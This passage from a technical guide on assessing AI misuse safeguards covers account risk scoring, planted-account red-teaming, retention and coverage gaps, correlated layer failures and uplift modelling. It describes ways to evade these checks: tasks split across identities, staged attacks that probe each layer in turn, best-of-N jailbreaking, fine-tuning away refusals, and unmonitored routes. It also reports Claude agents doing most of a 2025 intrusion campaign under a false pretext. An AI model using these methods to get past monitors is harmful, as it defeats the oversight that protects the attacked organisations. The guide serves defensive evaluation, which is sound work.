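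Monitoring also has a limit that better classifiers can't remove. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a service can't connect an attacker's identities and the attacker can keep retrying, no monitor that relies on the requests alone can reliably stop tasks split across those identities without blocking many harmless requests. They conclude that defenders also need something like reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers.

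### Scoring accounts and restricting the risky ones

Within one account, repeated alarms are much stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and the monitor flags 90% of an attacker's conversations and 0.1% of everyone else's. If the errors are independent, each flagged conversation multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.001, or 900:

odds after k flagged conversations = (1/1,000,000) × 900^k

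After one alarm, the probability that the account belongs to an attacker is about 1 in 1,100. It rises to about 45% after two alarms and above 99% after three. Conversations that pass without an alarm should lower the score.

Errors are rarely independent, though. If a monitor flags a virologist's first conversation because it mentions a dangerous virus, it will probably flag the next ten as well, and the formula will wrongly score the virologist as almost certainly an attacker. The assessor should check how real specialists score before accepting a threshold based on repeated alarms.

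OpenAI doesn't wait for near-certainty before it acts. When an account reaches a risk threshold for biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI may review it more deeply, first by machine and sometimes by hand. Depending on the product and the circumstances, it may then:

- monitor the account more closely
- block more of its requests
- prompt the user to apply for a trusted access programme
- withdraw advanced biological or cyber capabilities
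- suspend or ban the account

For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, Astra can refuse most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally answer. OpenAI trained a similar setting for biology, in which Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe responses. OpenAI has also given its monitors more context on high-risk users so they can catch misuse that develops over several conversations.

These intermediate steps are a sensible answer to the base-rate problem. A developer can't ban 10,000 people a day to stop nine, but it might reasonably make the model more cautious with them for a while. The burden on harmless users depends on how long the restriction lasts. If it never expired and each day's false alarms fell on new people, about 300,000 harmless users would be restricted after a month. The assessor should find out what removes an account from the stricter setting and whether users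 learn they are in it. The assessor can then send the same requests from an ordinary account and a restricted one to measure how much harmful help the setting prevents and how much legitimate work it stops.

Many people reach a model through another company's app, and their requests may all arrive under that company's account. OpenAI lets these companies attach a safety identifier to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest. The identifier is optional, so the assessor should ask what share of these requests include one.

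### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of planted misuse cases that the system flags |
| Time to detection | Time from the first harmful request to the first alarm |
| Time to action | Time from the first alarm to a restriction or ban |
| Help before the ban | Harmful help the user received by then, as a share of what the task needs |
| Reviewer workload | Alarms per reviewer per day, and the share that are real |
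| Return rate | Share of banned users who regain similar access within a set period |

Suppose a tester makes the first harmful request at 9:00 on Monday. The monitor flags the account at 15:00, and a reviewer bans it at 11:00 on Tuesday. Detection took 6 hours and review another 20. Suppose also that the task needed 20 useful answers, and the tester had 8 when the account was flagged and 18 when it was banned. The tester got more answers during review than before detection, so the developer should hire more reviewers or automatically restrict flagged accounts until they are reviewed, rather than build a better classifier.

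Undetected cases have no detection time, but if the assessor leaves them out, a system that catches only the clumsiest attackers will look fast. It is better to record the detection time of a missed case as at least the length of the test, and to report the detection rate next to the median detection time.

To measure how much help a user got before being banned, the assessor can grade the answers as in a filter test and ask a specialist which steps of the task they complete. The number of answers is a poor measure, because one working exploit may matter more than fifty explanations. For an agent, the assessor can measure how far the attack got.

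A low return rate may also mislead, because a developer counts only the returning users it recognises. Planted accounts solve this, because the testers running them know when they have returned.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a rare detailed account of monitoring and enforcement in practice. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

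The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a victim's database, and a person then reviewed the result in five to twenty minutes.

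The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, which no human could do by typing. A filter that reads only one exchange at a time would miss this pattern of use. A slower group would presumably have left less of a pattern.

After detecting the operation, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate, and worked with the authorities. By then, the group had taken passwords, system configurations and sensitive operational data. In the database example, Claude had also created a hidden account that the attackers could use to return. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Banning a Claude account does not revoke that access, so the warning probably helped those victims more than the ban did.

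The case gives only rough estimates of the measures. Ten days is an upper limit on the time from detection to the last ban in the investigation. The time to detection is unknown because Anthropic did not publish the date of the first harmful request. It also did not separate the damage done before detection from any damage during the ten days. The model sometimes invented findings or claimed to have passwords that did not work, which helped hold the attackers back. Newer models may make these errors less often, so a similar delay could now allow more harm.

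Anthropic responded by improving its cyber classifiers and starting work on earlier detection of autonomous attacks. A case it disclosed in 2026 shows a different difficulty. That spring, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, and the hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners. The hacktivist broke into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including data on people's political opinions.

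In this case, a score for the whole account would have averaged the attacker's activity with that of an innocent company. Banning the account would have punished the victim of the theft without stopping the attacker, who had other keys. Anthropic banned or otherwise disrupted the actors in all its published cases, but when keys are stolen, it is more useful to revoke the key and tell its owner. An assessor should therefore test whether the system detects when an established account suddenly behaves differently.

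### Testing with planted accounts

The most direct way to test this layer is to misuse the service deliberately, with permission, and see what happens. A few people at the developer must know about the test so that they can stop it and keep a false report from reaching the police. The reviewers should not know about it, as with false applications.

The assessor writes a scenario for each class of adversary:

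- A lone novice uses one account and asks fairly direct questions over several weeks.
- A skilled individual mixes the harmful project with ordinary work.
- An organised criminal group spreads a task over many accounts.

A state-backed team is again hard to imitate, though testers can reproduce the known features of the 2025 campaign. Test accounts need a history of normal use before the misuse starts, since a new account that immediately asks about pathogens is too easy to find. Cyber testers should attack only systems built for the test. Biological testers can ask questions that the developer's monitors treat as forbidden but that specialists have judged safe to answer.

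The test also needs accounts run by real security engineers and biologists whose harmless work looks suspicious. Without them, a developer could get a perfect score by banning everyone who mentions a virus.

For each planted account, the assessor records how far it got through the six steps. Of 40 planted accounts, for example, the system might log 38 and flag 30. Eighteen of those reach a human reviewer, who bans 15. The developer could truthfully claim that its monitor detects 75% of misuse, but enforcement stopped only 37.5%. The largest loss is in ranking, where 12 flagged accounts never reached a reviewer.

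A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many attackers the developer catches. If it catches 18 of 20 planted accounts, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Twenty accounts per class may be enough to expose a weak system, but not to show that a strong one misses fewer than 5% of attackers. Repeating the test every few months adds cases and shows whether staff can keep up during busy periods.

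After each ban, testers try to return using only the money, accounts and skill available to the class of adversary they are playing. One of the operators in Anthropic's 2026 report was back within days, so the assessor should watch for at least a month. The test should also cover appeals. It should be easy for a wrongly banned biologist to get an account back, but hard for a tester playing an attacker with a plausible excuse.

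Brown and colleagues offer a useful model for testing the automated part. For two months, six people attacked their 2026 monitor through 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs, with full access to its scores and groupings. It caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation, and 528 of 644 (82%) in which they tried to deceive the monitor with faked approvals and similar material. It also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, which it was not designed for, because testers reused variants of the same attack under different IDs. The testers found weaknesses that led to changes in the final design. But nobody had to choose among thousands of alarms or decide on a ban, so an assessor still needs to test those steps on the real service.

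### Warnings between companies

A developer can follow a user only on its own service. Anthropic said it could see only the Claude side of the 2025 campaign, and a banned user can move to another company's model. Companies therefore share what they learn. Anthropic passes intelligence to authorities and industry partners when it considers this appropriate, and its 2026 report included network addresses and other technical traces of several groups, which other companies can search for in their own records.

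Companies also need to share warnings quickly. One group in that report attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using much the same method each time. A warning from the first victim on the first day could have helped most of the others, but a quarterly report would have come too late to help any of them.

If two developers agree to take part, an assessor can test how well they share information about banned users. The first developer bans a tester's planted account and shares the details as it normally would, and the assessor measures how long the second takes to find the same tester's account on its own service. The test should also include a mistaken warning about a harmless user, because if the second developer bans people without checking the warnings it receives, one reviewer's error can shut a person out of several services.

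### Why the published evidence is thin

Anyone with an account can test a filter, because the block is visible at once. Outsiders can't observe an alarm, a review queue or a reviewer's decision. If an account still works, they can't tell whether the monitor missed the misuse or a reviewer is still gathering evidence.

Developers' threat reports cover only the attackers they caught. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from that without knowing how many it missed. In the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, the only misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models was one case of distillation. This could mean that stronger safeguards kept attackers away, or that the most careful attackers escaped notice.

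Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. An attacker who knew the exact thresholds could stay just below them, and real conversations contain private information. Academic researchers therefore mostly work with simulated traffic. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of its Astra system card as a public summary of an internal report containing details that might help attackers. The public version reports how the real-time monitor performed on test conversations. For account enforcement, it lists the possible actions but gives no detection rates or times.

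A developer could keep its thresholds and detection methods secret and still publish the share of planted accounts it caught, the median time to a ban and the return rate for each class of adversary. It could also let an outside assessor run the test and confirm the figures.

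## Finding routes that a layer does not cover

A monitor that catches 90% of planted accounts catches nobody on a product where the developer hasn't switched it on. For example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Red-team results for those classifiers, however good, were no evidence that those chats were protected.

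A layer's coverage is the share of routes to the model on which the layer is active. To measure it, an assessor needs a complete list of routes to the model.

### Drawing up the inventory

A route is any combination of product, model and customer terms that lets someone get an answer from the model. The developer's price list and documentation show the public ones: the consumer app, the API, cloud platforms, resellers' apps and any fine-tuning service. Contracts show which customers are exempt from filters and whose conversations aren't stored. Employees, contractors and outside testers have routes too, often to versions with weaker safeguards.

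People forget routes when they write such a list, so the assessor should check it against traffic. If the model's servers answered 500 million requests last week and the filter scored 496 million, the other four million arrived by some route without a filter. The assessor can make the same comparison with the monitoring logs. A weekly count like this would probably have exposed the contractor gap within days.

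A single product can also contain several routes. Anthropic's *API and data retention* shows that whether a conversation is stored depends on the product, the model, the features in use and the workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. A customer can have one workspace where Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days and another where it keeps none. The assessor should test these settings where possible. For example, the Claude API is supposed to reject requests to Claude Fable 5 from a workspace whose settings don't meet the storage requirement, so a tester can send one and check for an error.

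On cloud platforms, coverage depends on what the model's maker and the cloud company have agreed on. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the terms on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using other companies' models. AWS stores all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, it stores only what a classifier has flagged, so an attack made up of harmless-looking requests may leave nothing to review. AWS's *Data retention* adds that AWS staff review customers' content only if the model's maker requires it.

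AWS does not share the stored conversations with the maker. If an attacker does half of a project through Bedrock and half through the maker's own API, neither company has the whole record.

Coverage can also lapse by accident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) mentions a bug that weakened a biological safeguard on one of Fable 5's routes for a few days after launch. The assessor should therefore repeat the traffic count after every launch.

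### How one route decides the result

Suppose a developer must show that a skilled individual needs more than 200 hours to get a given amount of harmful help. The table gives invented results for its seven routes. Each figure is the fewest hours any tester needed, including time spent getting access.

| Route | Share of traffic | Refusals | Filters | Access controls | Monitoring | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
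| Consumer app | 60% | Yes | Yes | Basic | Yes | 240 |
| API | 20% | Yes | Yes | Basic | Yes | 230 |
| Cloud platform | 12% | Yes | Yes | Yes | By the cloud company | 215 |
| Resellers' apps | 4% | Yes | Yes | None on end users | Whole account only | 205 |
| Fine-tuning service | 1% | Weakened | Yes | Yes | Yes | 210 |
| Vetted customers exempt from filters | 1% | Yes | No | Strict | Yes | 220 |
| Customers whose data is not stored | 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 60 |

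The stack fails because the fastest tester got through in 60 hours, using a route that carries 2% of the traffic. The average across all routes, weighted by traffic, is about 230 hours, which would pass, but it is misleading because attackers choose their route. The fastest tester spent 20 hours obtaining a login to an account whose data the developer doesn't store, and then 40 hours finding a jailbreak. The other routes took longer mostly because the developer kept banning testers while they experimented.

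Doubling the hours needed on the consumer app would raise the average to about 374 but leave the result at 60. Monitoring the last route as well as the API might raise the result to 205, because the weakest route would then be the resellers' apps.

The result differs between classes of adversary because they can't all use the same routes. A lone novice who doesn't know how to get a stolen login is limited to the app, the API and the resellers, where even this skilled tester needed at least 205 hours.

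An unmonitored route can also weaken the monitored ones. An attacker can develop a jailbreak on the unmonitored route, where nobody will ban them, then use it on the consumer app in a handful of requests. Testers should try this sequence, since testing each route separately would miss it.

### Zero data retention

Many banks, hospitals and law firms can't let another company keep their conversations. Developers offer them zero data retention (ZDR), which means discarding each request and answer after processing it. This conflicts with monitoring, which has to compare requests over time.

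Under ZDR, the model can still refuse, and filters can still check each exchange as it happens. Anthropic also keeps the classifier results and may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. But it doesn't keep conversations that no classifier flagged, and an investigator would need those to recognise a task split into harmless parts.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes small changes to the same request, often hundreds of times, until one version gets through. Stored classifier results might still reveal this attack, because the classifier would flag many of the failed attempts. The results would be much less useful against a task split across conversations. In OpenAI's example, reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), somebody asks about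 a flaw in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models. It admitted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but considered storage essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. There is some evidence for this. According to rud.is, Anthropic had seen attackers use compromised accounts and keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across requests.

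Thirty days is still short for a biology project. If a novice spreads one over six months, a reviewer can never see more than about a sixth of it at once, apart from any conversations a classifier flagged.

Competitors didn't follow. In August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR and was testing a different way to detect patterns. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promised a similar system and allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until that system was ready. On Bedrock, the exemption lasts until 31 December 2026. So for several months, some large organisations could use very capable models without monitoring that Anthropic had called essential. These customers are unlikely to be attackers, but attackers have good reason to steal their logins. An assessor should list a temporary exemption like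 this as a separate route, with its end date.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's attempt to monitor conversations without keeping them. It entered public beta in November 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The customer's requests and Claude's answers go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys.
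2. Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that somebody has stolen a login.
3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert without any prompts or answers in it. Anthropic calls this a "Safety Case", which has nothing to do with the structured argument of the same name.
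4. The customer's security team collects the alert, looks up the conversations and decides what to do.

Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations. On Bedrock and on Google's own managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in that company's environment. EFS did not yet support Microsoft Foundry, a platform for AI models, when the beta began. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so the assessor has to record which each customer has chosen.

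EFS also closes some routes. It rejects new batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests to be answered later, and Anthropic's hosted agent service does not run under it.

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, differs mainly in what the developer learns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide on enforcement, and a customer who wants to appeal can share the conversations. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September.

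| Arrangement | Where conversations are stored | Can software compare requests? | Who can investigate an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day storage, direct API | Anthropic | Yes | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's older ZDR | Nowhere, unless flagged | No | Anthropic, for flagged content |
| EFS | Customer's cloud | Yes | Customer |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Customer's systems, or OpenAI's under customer keys | Yes | Customer; OpenAI sees category and severity |

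EFS should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose key has been stolen wants to know, can tell its own engineers' work from a stranger's, and can revoke the key at once. But as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. An alert that arrives on Friday evening may not be read until Monday, long after a three-hour attack has ended.

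Alerting the customer works much less well when the customer is the attacker. If a front company passed Anthropic's eligibility checks, the alert would go to the people it concerned and might prompt them to change their methods. An employee on the customer's security team could also close an alert about their own work. Assessors should therefore ask whether Anthropic also receives a signal, and whether it can suspend an account when the customer does nothing. OpenAI's design has a clear advantage here, though a reviewer who knows only that an alert is "cyber, severe" will find it hard to tell a penetration tester from a thief.

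To test EFS, an assessor needs a willing customer. Testers run a split task through the customer's account, and the assessor records how long the alert takes to appear, how long it goes unread, and when someone revokes the login. The customer should also delete some stored conversations or withdraw the monitor's access to the storage. If the model keeps answering afterwards, any customer can turn off the monitoring and keep using the model.

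### Stolen and openly released weights

Every route described so far goes through the developer's computers or a partner's. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware, without hosted filters, identity checks, logs or bans. The developer can't fix a flaw in that copy or take the copy back. A thief can also use the copy to search for jailbreaks in private and then try them on the hosted version.

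Theft and open release affect the stack in the same way but give the model to different people. A thief is likely to be well funded, and RAND's security levels describe how hard the theft should be. Anyone can download an open model, including the lone novice, and companies that rent out computing power will run it for people without suitable hardware. These companies can add filters, but an attacker can choose one that doesn't.

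Only the safeguards inside the model remain, and most are easy to remove. The Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo refusal training. It also warns that a small amount of new training may restore dangerous knowledge that developers made a model "unlearn" after training.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training text holds up better. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 experiment with filtered training data, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That is a substantial obstacle for a novice, although a team with the right documents and enough computing power could train the models for longer. The models had only 6.9 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to much larger ones. Filtering also doesn't prevent a user from supplying the missing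 knowledge in a prompt. It is less promising for cybersecurity because the relevant knowledge is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

An assessor should give an open model almost no credit for refusals, and some credit for filtered training data if testers have tried to train the knowledge back in. A hosted model's grade holds only while its weights remain secure.

### The argument from available alternatives

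If attackers can download a capable model, guarding a hosted one may achieve little. Suppose that a novice's biological project has a 1% chance of success without AI, 4% with the best open model and 6% with an unguarded hosted model. Perfect safeguards on the hosted model would reduce the chance only from 6% to 4%, because the novice would switch to the open one. Comparing the hosted model with no AI would overstate the benefit as five percentage points. Once an open model also gives the novice a 6% chance, safeguards on the hosted model would not reduce the risk.

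People do switch models. The operator of the covert platform for virologists used other models for requests that Claude would refuse. Safeguards also slow defenders, which is harder to justify when they barely hinder attackers.

The difference still matters for as long as it lasts. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI put the gap between open and closed models at roughly four to eight months. At the 300 attempts a year in the example above, an eight-month lead would cover 200 attempts. Safeguards that cut the chance of success by two percentage points would then prevent about four successful attacks. Over a four-month lead, they would prevent about two. Each new hosted model can reopen the gap, so the benefit may recur.

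In cybersecurity, a few months can matter more than that calculation implies, because defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable one. If open models trailed Astra by the same interval, they would match its September 2026 abilities between January and May 2027. That is a rough estimate at best, because the lag in finding unknown flaws may differ from the lag in general ability, and removing an open model's refusals takes some skill.

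The argument is also easy to abuse. A developer could claim that its own safeguards are pointless because FAR.AI jailbroke the two hosted models for less than $300 each. But if every developer relaxed its safeguards because the others' were weak, they would all add to the risk. An open model is a better baseline because nobody can recall it, whereas a hosted model's developer can still fix its weak safeguards.

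On balance, the argument justifies lighter safeguards for capabilities that open models already provide, but not for those that only the newest hosted models have. To apply it, an assessor should remove the best open model's refusals and then give it the same dangerous tasks as the hosted model. Otherwise, the open model's refusals would make the hosted model's lead look larger than it is.

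## Combining the results into an estimate of risk

By this stage the assessor has results in several forms: hours for the filters, approval rates for false applications, detection rates and delays for monitoring, and a list of routes that some layers don't cover. But the requirement is stated as an amount of harm, such as T expected deaths a year. The assessor therefore has to estimate what the layers achieve together, and then how many successful attacks that would prevent.

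### Why failure rates rarely multiply

Suppose refusal training lets through 10% of harmful requests, a filter misses 5% and later review misses 20%. If the three layers fail independently, these rates can be multiplied, and one harmful request in a thousand gets past all of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If whatever defeats one technique also defeats the rest, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so they protect no better than one.

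Real layers fall somewhere between these extremes. For two layers that face the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if ρ is 0, but 5.5% if ρ is 0.5. The second layer still helps when ρ is 0.5, but it stops only 45% of the attacks that got past the first layer, rather than 90%.

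*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much this matters for checks on AI agents, using 560 dangerous actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. The paper also tested a judge paired with a set of fixed rules that look for patterns in the text. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, almost exactly what multiplying their separate miss rates predicts. Rules and language models presumably make different mistakes, while two language models tend to fail on the same cases.

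Yang's results also show that a layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but it caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral to a human counted as a catch. An assessor should count a flagged request as stopped only if someone acts on the flag in time.

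Nuclear engineers require layers of protection to be independent, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). The rule is meant to prevent common-cause failures, in which one weakness defeats several layers at once. It is hard to follow in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also cites evidence that the errors of different AI models become more correlated as the models improve.

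A developer may well build its refusals, filters and monitors from the same base model and the same list of forbidden topics. If the list omits a topic, all three will probably miss it. A stolen login to a vetted account also defeats several layers at once, because it gets an attacker past the identity check and some of the filters. Similarly, a logging fault disables both monitoring and bans. The assessor should list everything that two or more layers share, then work out which protections would remain if each shared part failed.

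Both the formula and Yang's figures describe fixed inputs, so they are less reliable when attackers adapt. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a set of safeguards on a small, older open model, first one at a time and then together. The strongest safeguard stopped nearly everything, so they also tested the other six without it. Together, those six let through 57% of the harmful behaviours. Counting only the behaviours that had got past each of the six on its own would have predicted 47%, and multiplying the six failure rates would have predicted about 14%. Multiplying gives too low a figure partly because each rate already includes the underlying model's own refusals, which are then counted six times.

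Four of the six layers blocked almost nothing, so these percentages are weak evidence about a commercial service. The direction of the error is more important. Separate tests overstated how strong the stack was and understated how much trouble it caused legitimate users. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, whereas the separate tests had predicted 60%.

Stacking layers can lose most of its benefit if attackers can tell which layer blocked them. Suppose each of three layers takes 100 tries to beat. An attacker who learns nothing from a failure may need a million tries to beat all three at once, but one who can work on each layer in turn needs about 300. In an experiment with open safeguard models, *STACK* (2025) found that a staged attack got past a layered pipeline on 71% of clearly harmful requests. Developers can make such attacks harder by giving the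 same refusal whichever layer blocked the request, and testers should check whether the service reveals the layer in some other way.

If an assessor can't attack the layers together and has only each layer's separate results on the same prompts, the strongest layer's failure rate is a safer estimate than the product of all the layers' failure rates. This is because the layers together can't miss more of those prompts than the strongest layer misses alone.

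### How bans strengthen a filter

Bans and filters do reinforce each other, sometimes enormously. Suppose that each attempt to get a harmful answer has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of causing a ban, and otherwise achieves nothing. An attacker who needs ten answers will make 500 attempts on average and lose 50 accounts. If n is the number of answers needed, s the chance of success, b the chance of a ban, m the time per attempt and R the time it takes to replace an account, the expected total is:

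time = (n/s) × (m + bR)

The table assumes that an attempt takes three minutes and that the attacker replaces accounts one at a time.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts | Accounts lost | Total time if replacement takes half an hour | Total time if replacement takes two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 50 | 50 hours | About 100 weeks |
| 90%, with a universal jailbreak | 11 | 1.1 | About 1 hour | Just over 2 weeks |

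Without bans, the filter would delay this attacker by only 25 hours. Bans and slow account replacement extend the delay to nearly two years, because every failed attempt risks a ban. A filter that blocks most attempts can therefore be valuable even if a patient attacker could eventually beat it.

The universal jailbreak removes nearly all of this protection, although the identity checks haven't changed. The attacker now fails about once, and so loses about one account. Even this estimate is optimistic for the defender, because the example keeps the chance of a ban at 10%, and a method that hides a request from the filter may also hide it from the monitor. If the chance of a ban fell to 1%, nine attackers in ten would get all ten answers without losing an account.

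The 100-week estimate also holds only if the adversary replaces accounts one at a time. A group that can apply for fifty accounts at once waits two weeks, and a group that already has hundreds doesn't wait at all. The assessor should estimate how many accounts each class of adversary can prepare in parallel, as well as how long each one takes.

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a January 2024 post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, used similar reasoning to argue that developers could prevent catastrophic misuse without solving jailbreaks. If a biological project needs 100 requests and monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each one, the developer has a 99.4% chance of catching the person before they finish.

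That figure holds only if the catches are independent. Redwood Research concedes that the approach fails against someone who can jailbreak the model and get past the monitors consistently, and hopes that early bans will leave attackers too few tries to find such a method. It also accepts that with more than about 200 attackers, one might get through by luck. Even with a 99.4% chance of catching each attacker, the chance that at least one of 200 would get through is about 70%.

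### From red-team hours to an evasion cost curve

Clymer and colleagues offer a way to measure this interaction instead of assuming the probabilities. They estimate the evasion cost, which generally includes the time and money an adversary must spend, and the exposure they must accept, to get a given amount of harmful help. In their example, they count only time.

The main evaluation tests most of the layers together. Testers try to get answers to a fixed set of requests while facing refusals, filters and monitoring. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer tells them so and adds a penalty to their recorded time instead of banning them, because real bans would keep interrupting the search for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. The penalty still gives testers a reason to avoid detection.

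A separate ban evaluation determines the size of the penalty. Another red team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. The developer needs to run this evaluation only once for each set of identity checks, and may be able to rely on existing studies.

Suppose the ban evaluation finds that a novice needs eight hours to replace an account. Three testers then work until they have useful answers to half of the requests:

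| Tester | Hours worked | Bans | Evasion cost at 8 hours per ban | Evasion cost at half an hour per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 | 240 hours | 52.5 hours |
| B | 110 | 4 | 142 hours | 112 hours |
| C | 150 | 10 | 230 hours | 155 hours |

Tester A finished first, but only by being reckless, and has the highest total time when accounts are hard to replace. The stack fails a 200-hour requirement because of tester B, who was careful. The last column applies the same tests to an adversary with a ready supply of accounts, against whom the stack does much worse. This avoids a second red-team exercise, but the result is approximate, because B would probably have worked faster and less carefully if banned accounts had been that easy to replace.

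An assessor who records when each tester completes each request can plot a curve for each tester, showing requests completed against time spent evading the safeguards. A steady climb suggests that every request needs a new trick, while a long flat stretch followed by a jump suggests a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues combine the curves and extend them into a smooth trend, which gives a probability distribution for the time needed to evade the safeguards for any number of requests.

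Extending the trend is the least reliable step. If the longest test lasted 150 hours, nobody has observed what happens at 1,000 hours, and extending the trend in a straight line would not account for a jailbreak found at hour 160. Clymer and colleagues therefore prefer tests that continue after release, for instance through a bounty.

The same separation helps with patching, in which the developer retrains its safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester who finds a jailbreak could send the whole set of requests before the nightly update, but a real novice gains less from rushing because they can use only a few answers a day. In the example, the developer therefore updates the safeguards during the test every 24 hours or after three successful requests, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer can make several variations of each one and give them to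 different testers to see how well the patches work.

### The uplift model

Tester B's 142 hours would stop somebody who gives up after a weekend, but not somebody prepared to spend a year. To convert evasion cost into risk, Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model, which combines it with estimates of how long attackers persist and how likely they are to succeed. It has these inputs:

- a, the expected number of attempts per year
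- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that people invest in an attempt
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t), the chance that an attempt lasting t succeeds with no AI assistant, with an unprotected one and with a protected one
- Q, the number of harmful requests per day that a person makes to an unprotected assistant
- E(r), the time a person spends evading safeguards to get answers to r requests

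The yearly risk in each situation is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success across people with different amounts of patience:

R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is the difference between them:

U = R_post − R_none

The paper's equation for R_none contains p_pre, which is evidently a misprint for p_none. As printed, the equation would give an uplift of zero for safeguards that did nothing.

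A final equation uses the red-team results to derive p_post from p_pre:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In words, safeguards add a delay of E(r) but don't change what a person achieves with r answers. At two requests a day, 60 requests take 30 days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 60 days, the person has the same chance of success on day 90 as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards.

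The equation can give odd results for very strong safeguards. If the delay is long enough, p_post falls below p_none, and the equation implies that the safeguards leave attackers worse off than they would be in a world without AI. Some attackers may waste months on jailbreaks, but others will give up on the assistant and carry on without it. A cautious assessor would use p_none wherever p_post falls below it.

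### A worked case

Suppose that half of those who attempt an attack persist for one month, 40% for three months and 10% for twelve, and that safeguards triple the time needed to make the same progress. These figures are invented.

| Time invested | Share of actors | Success without AI | Success with an unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
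| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
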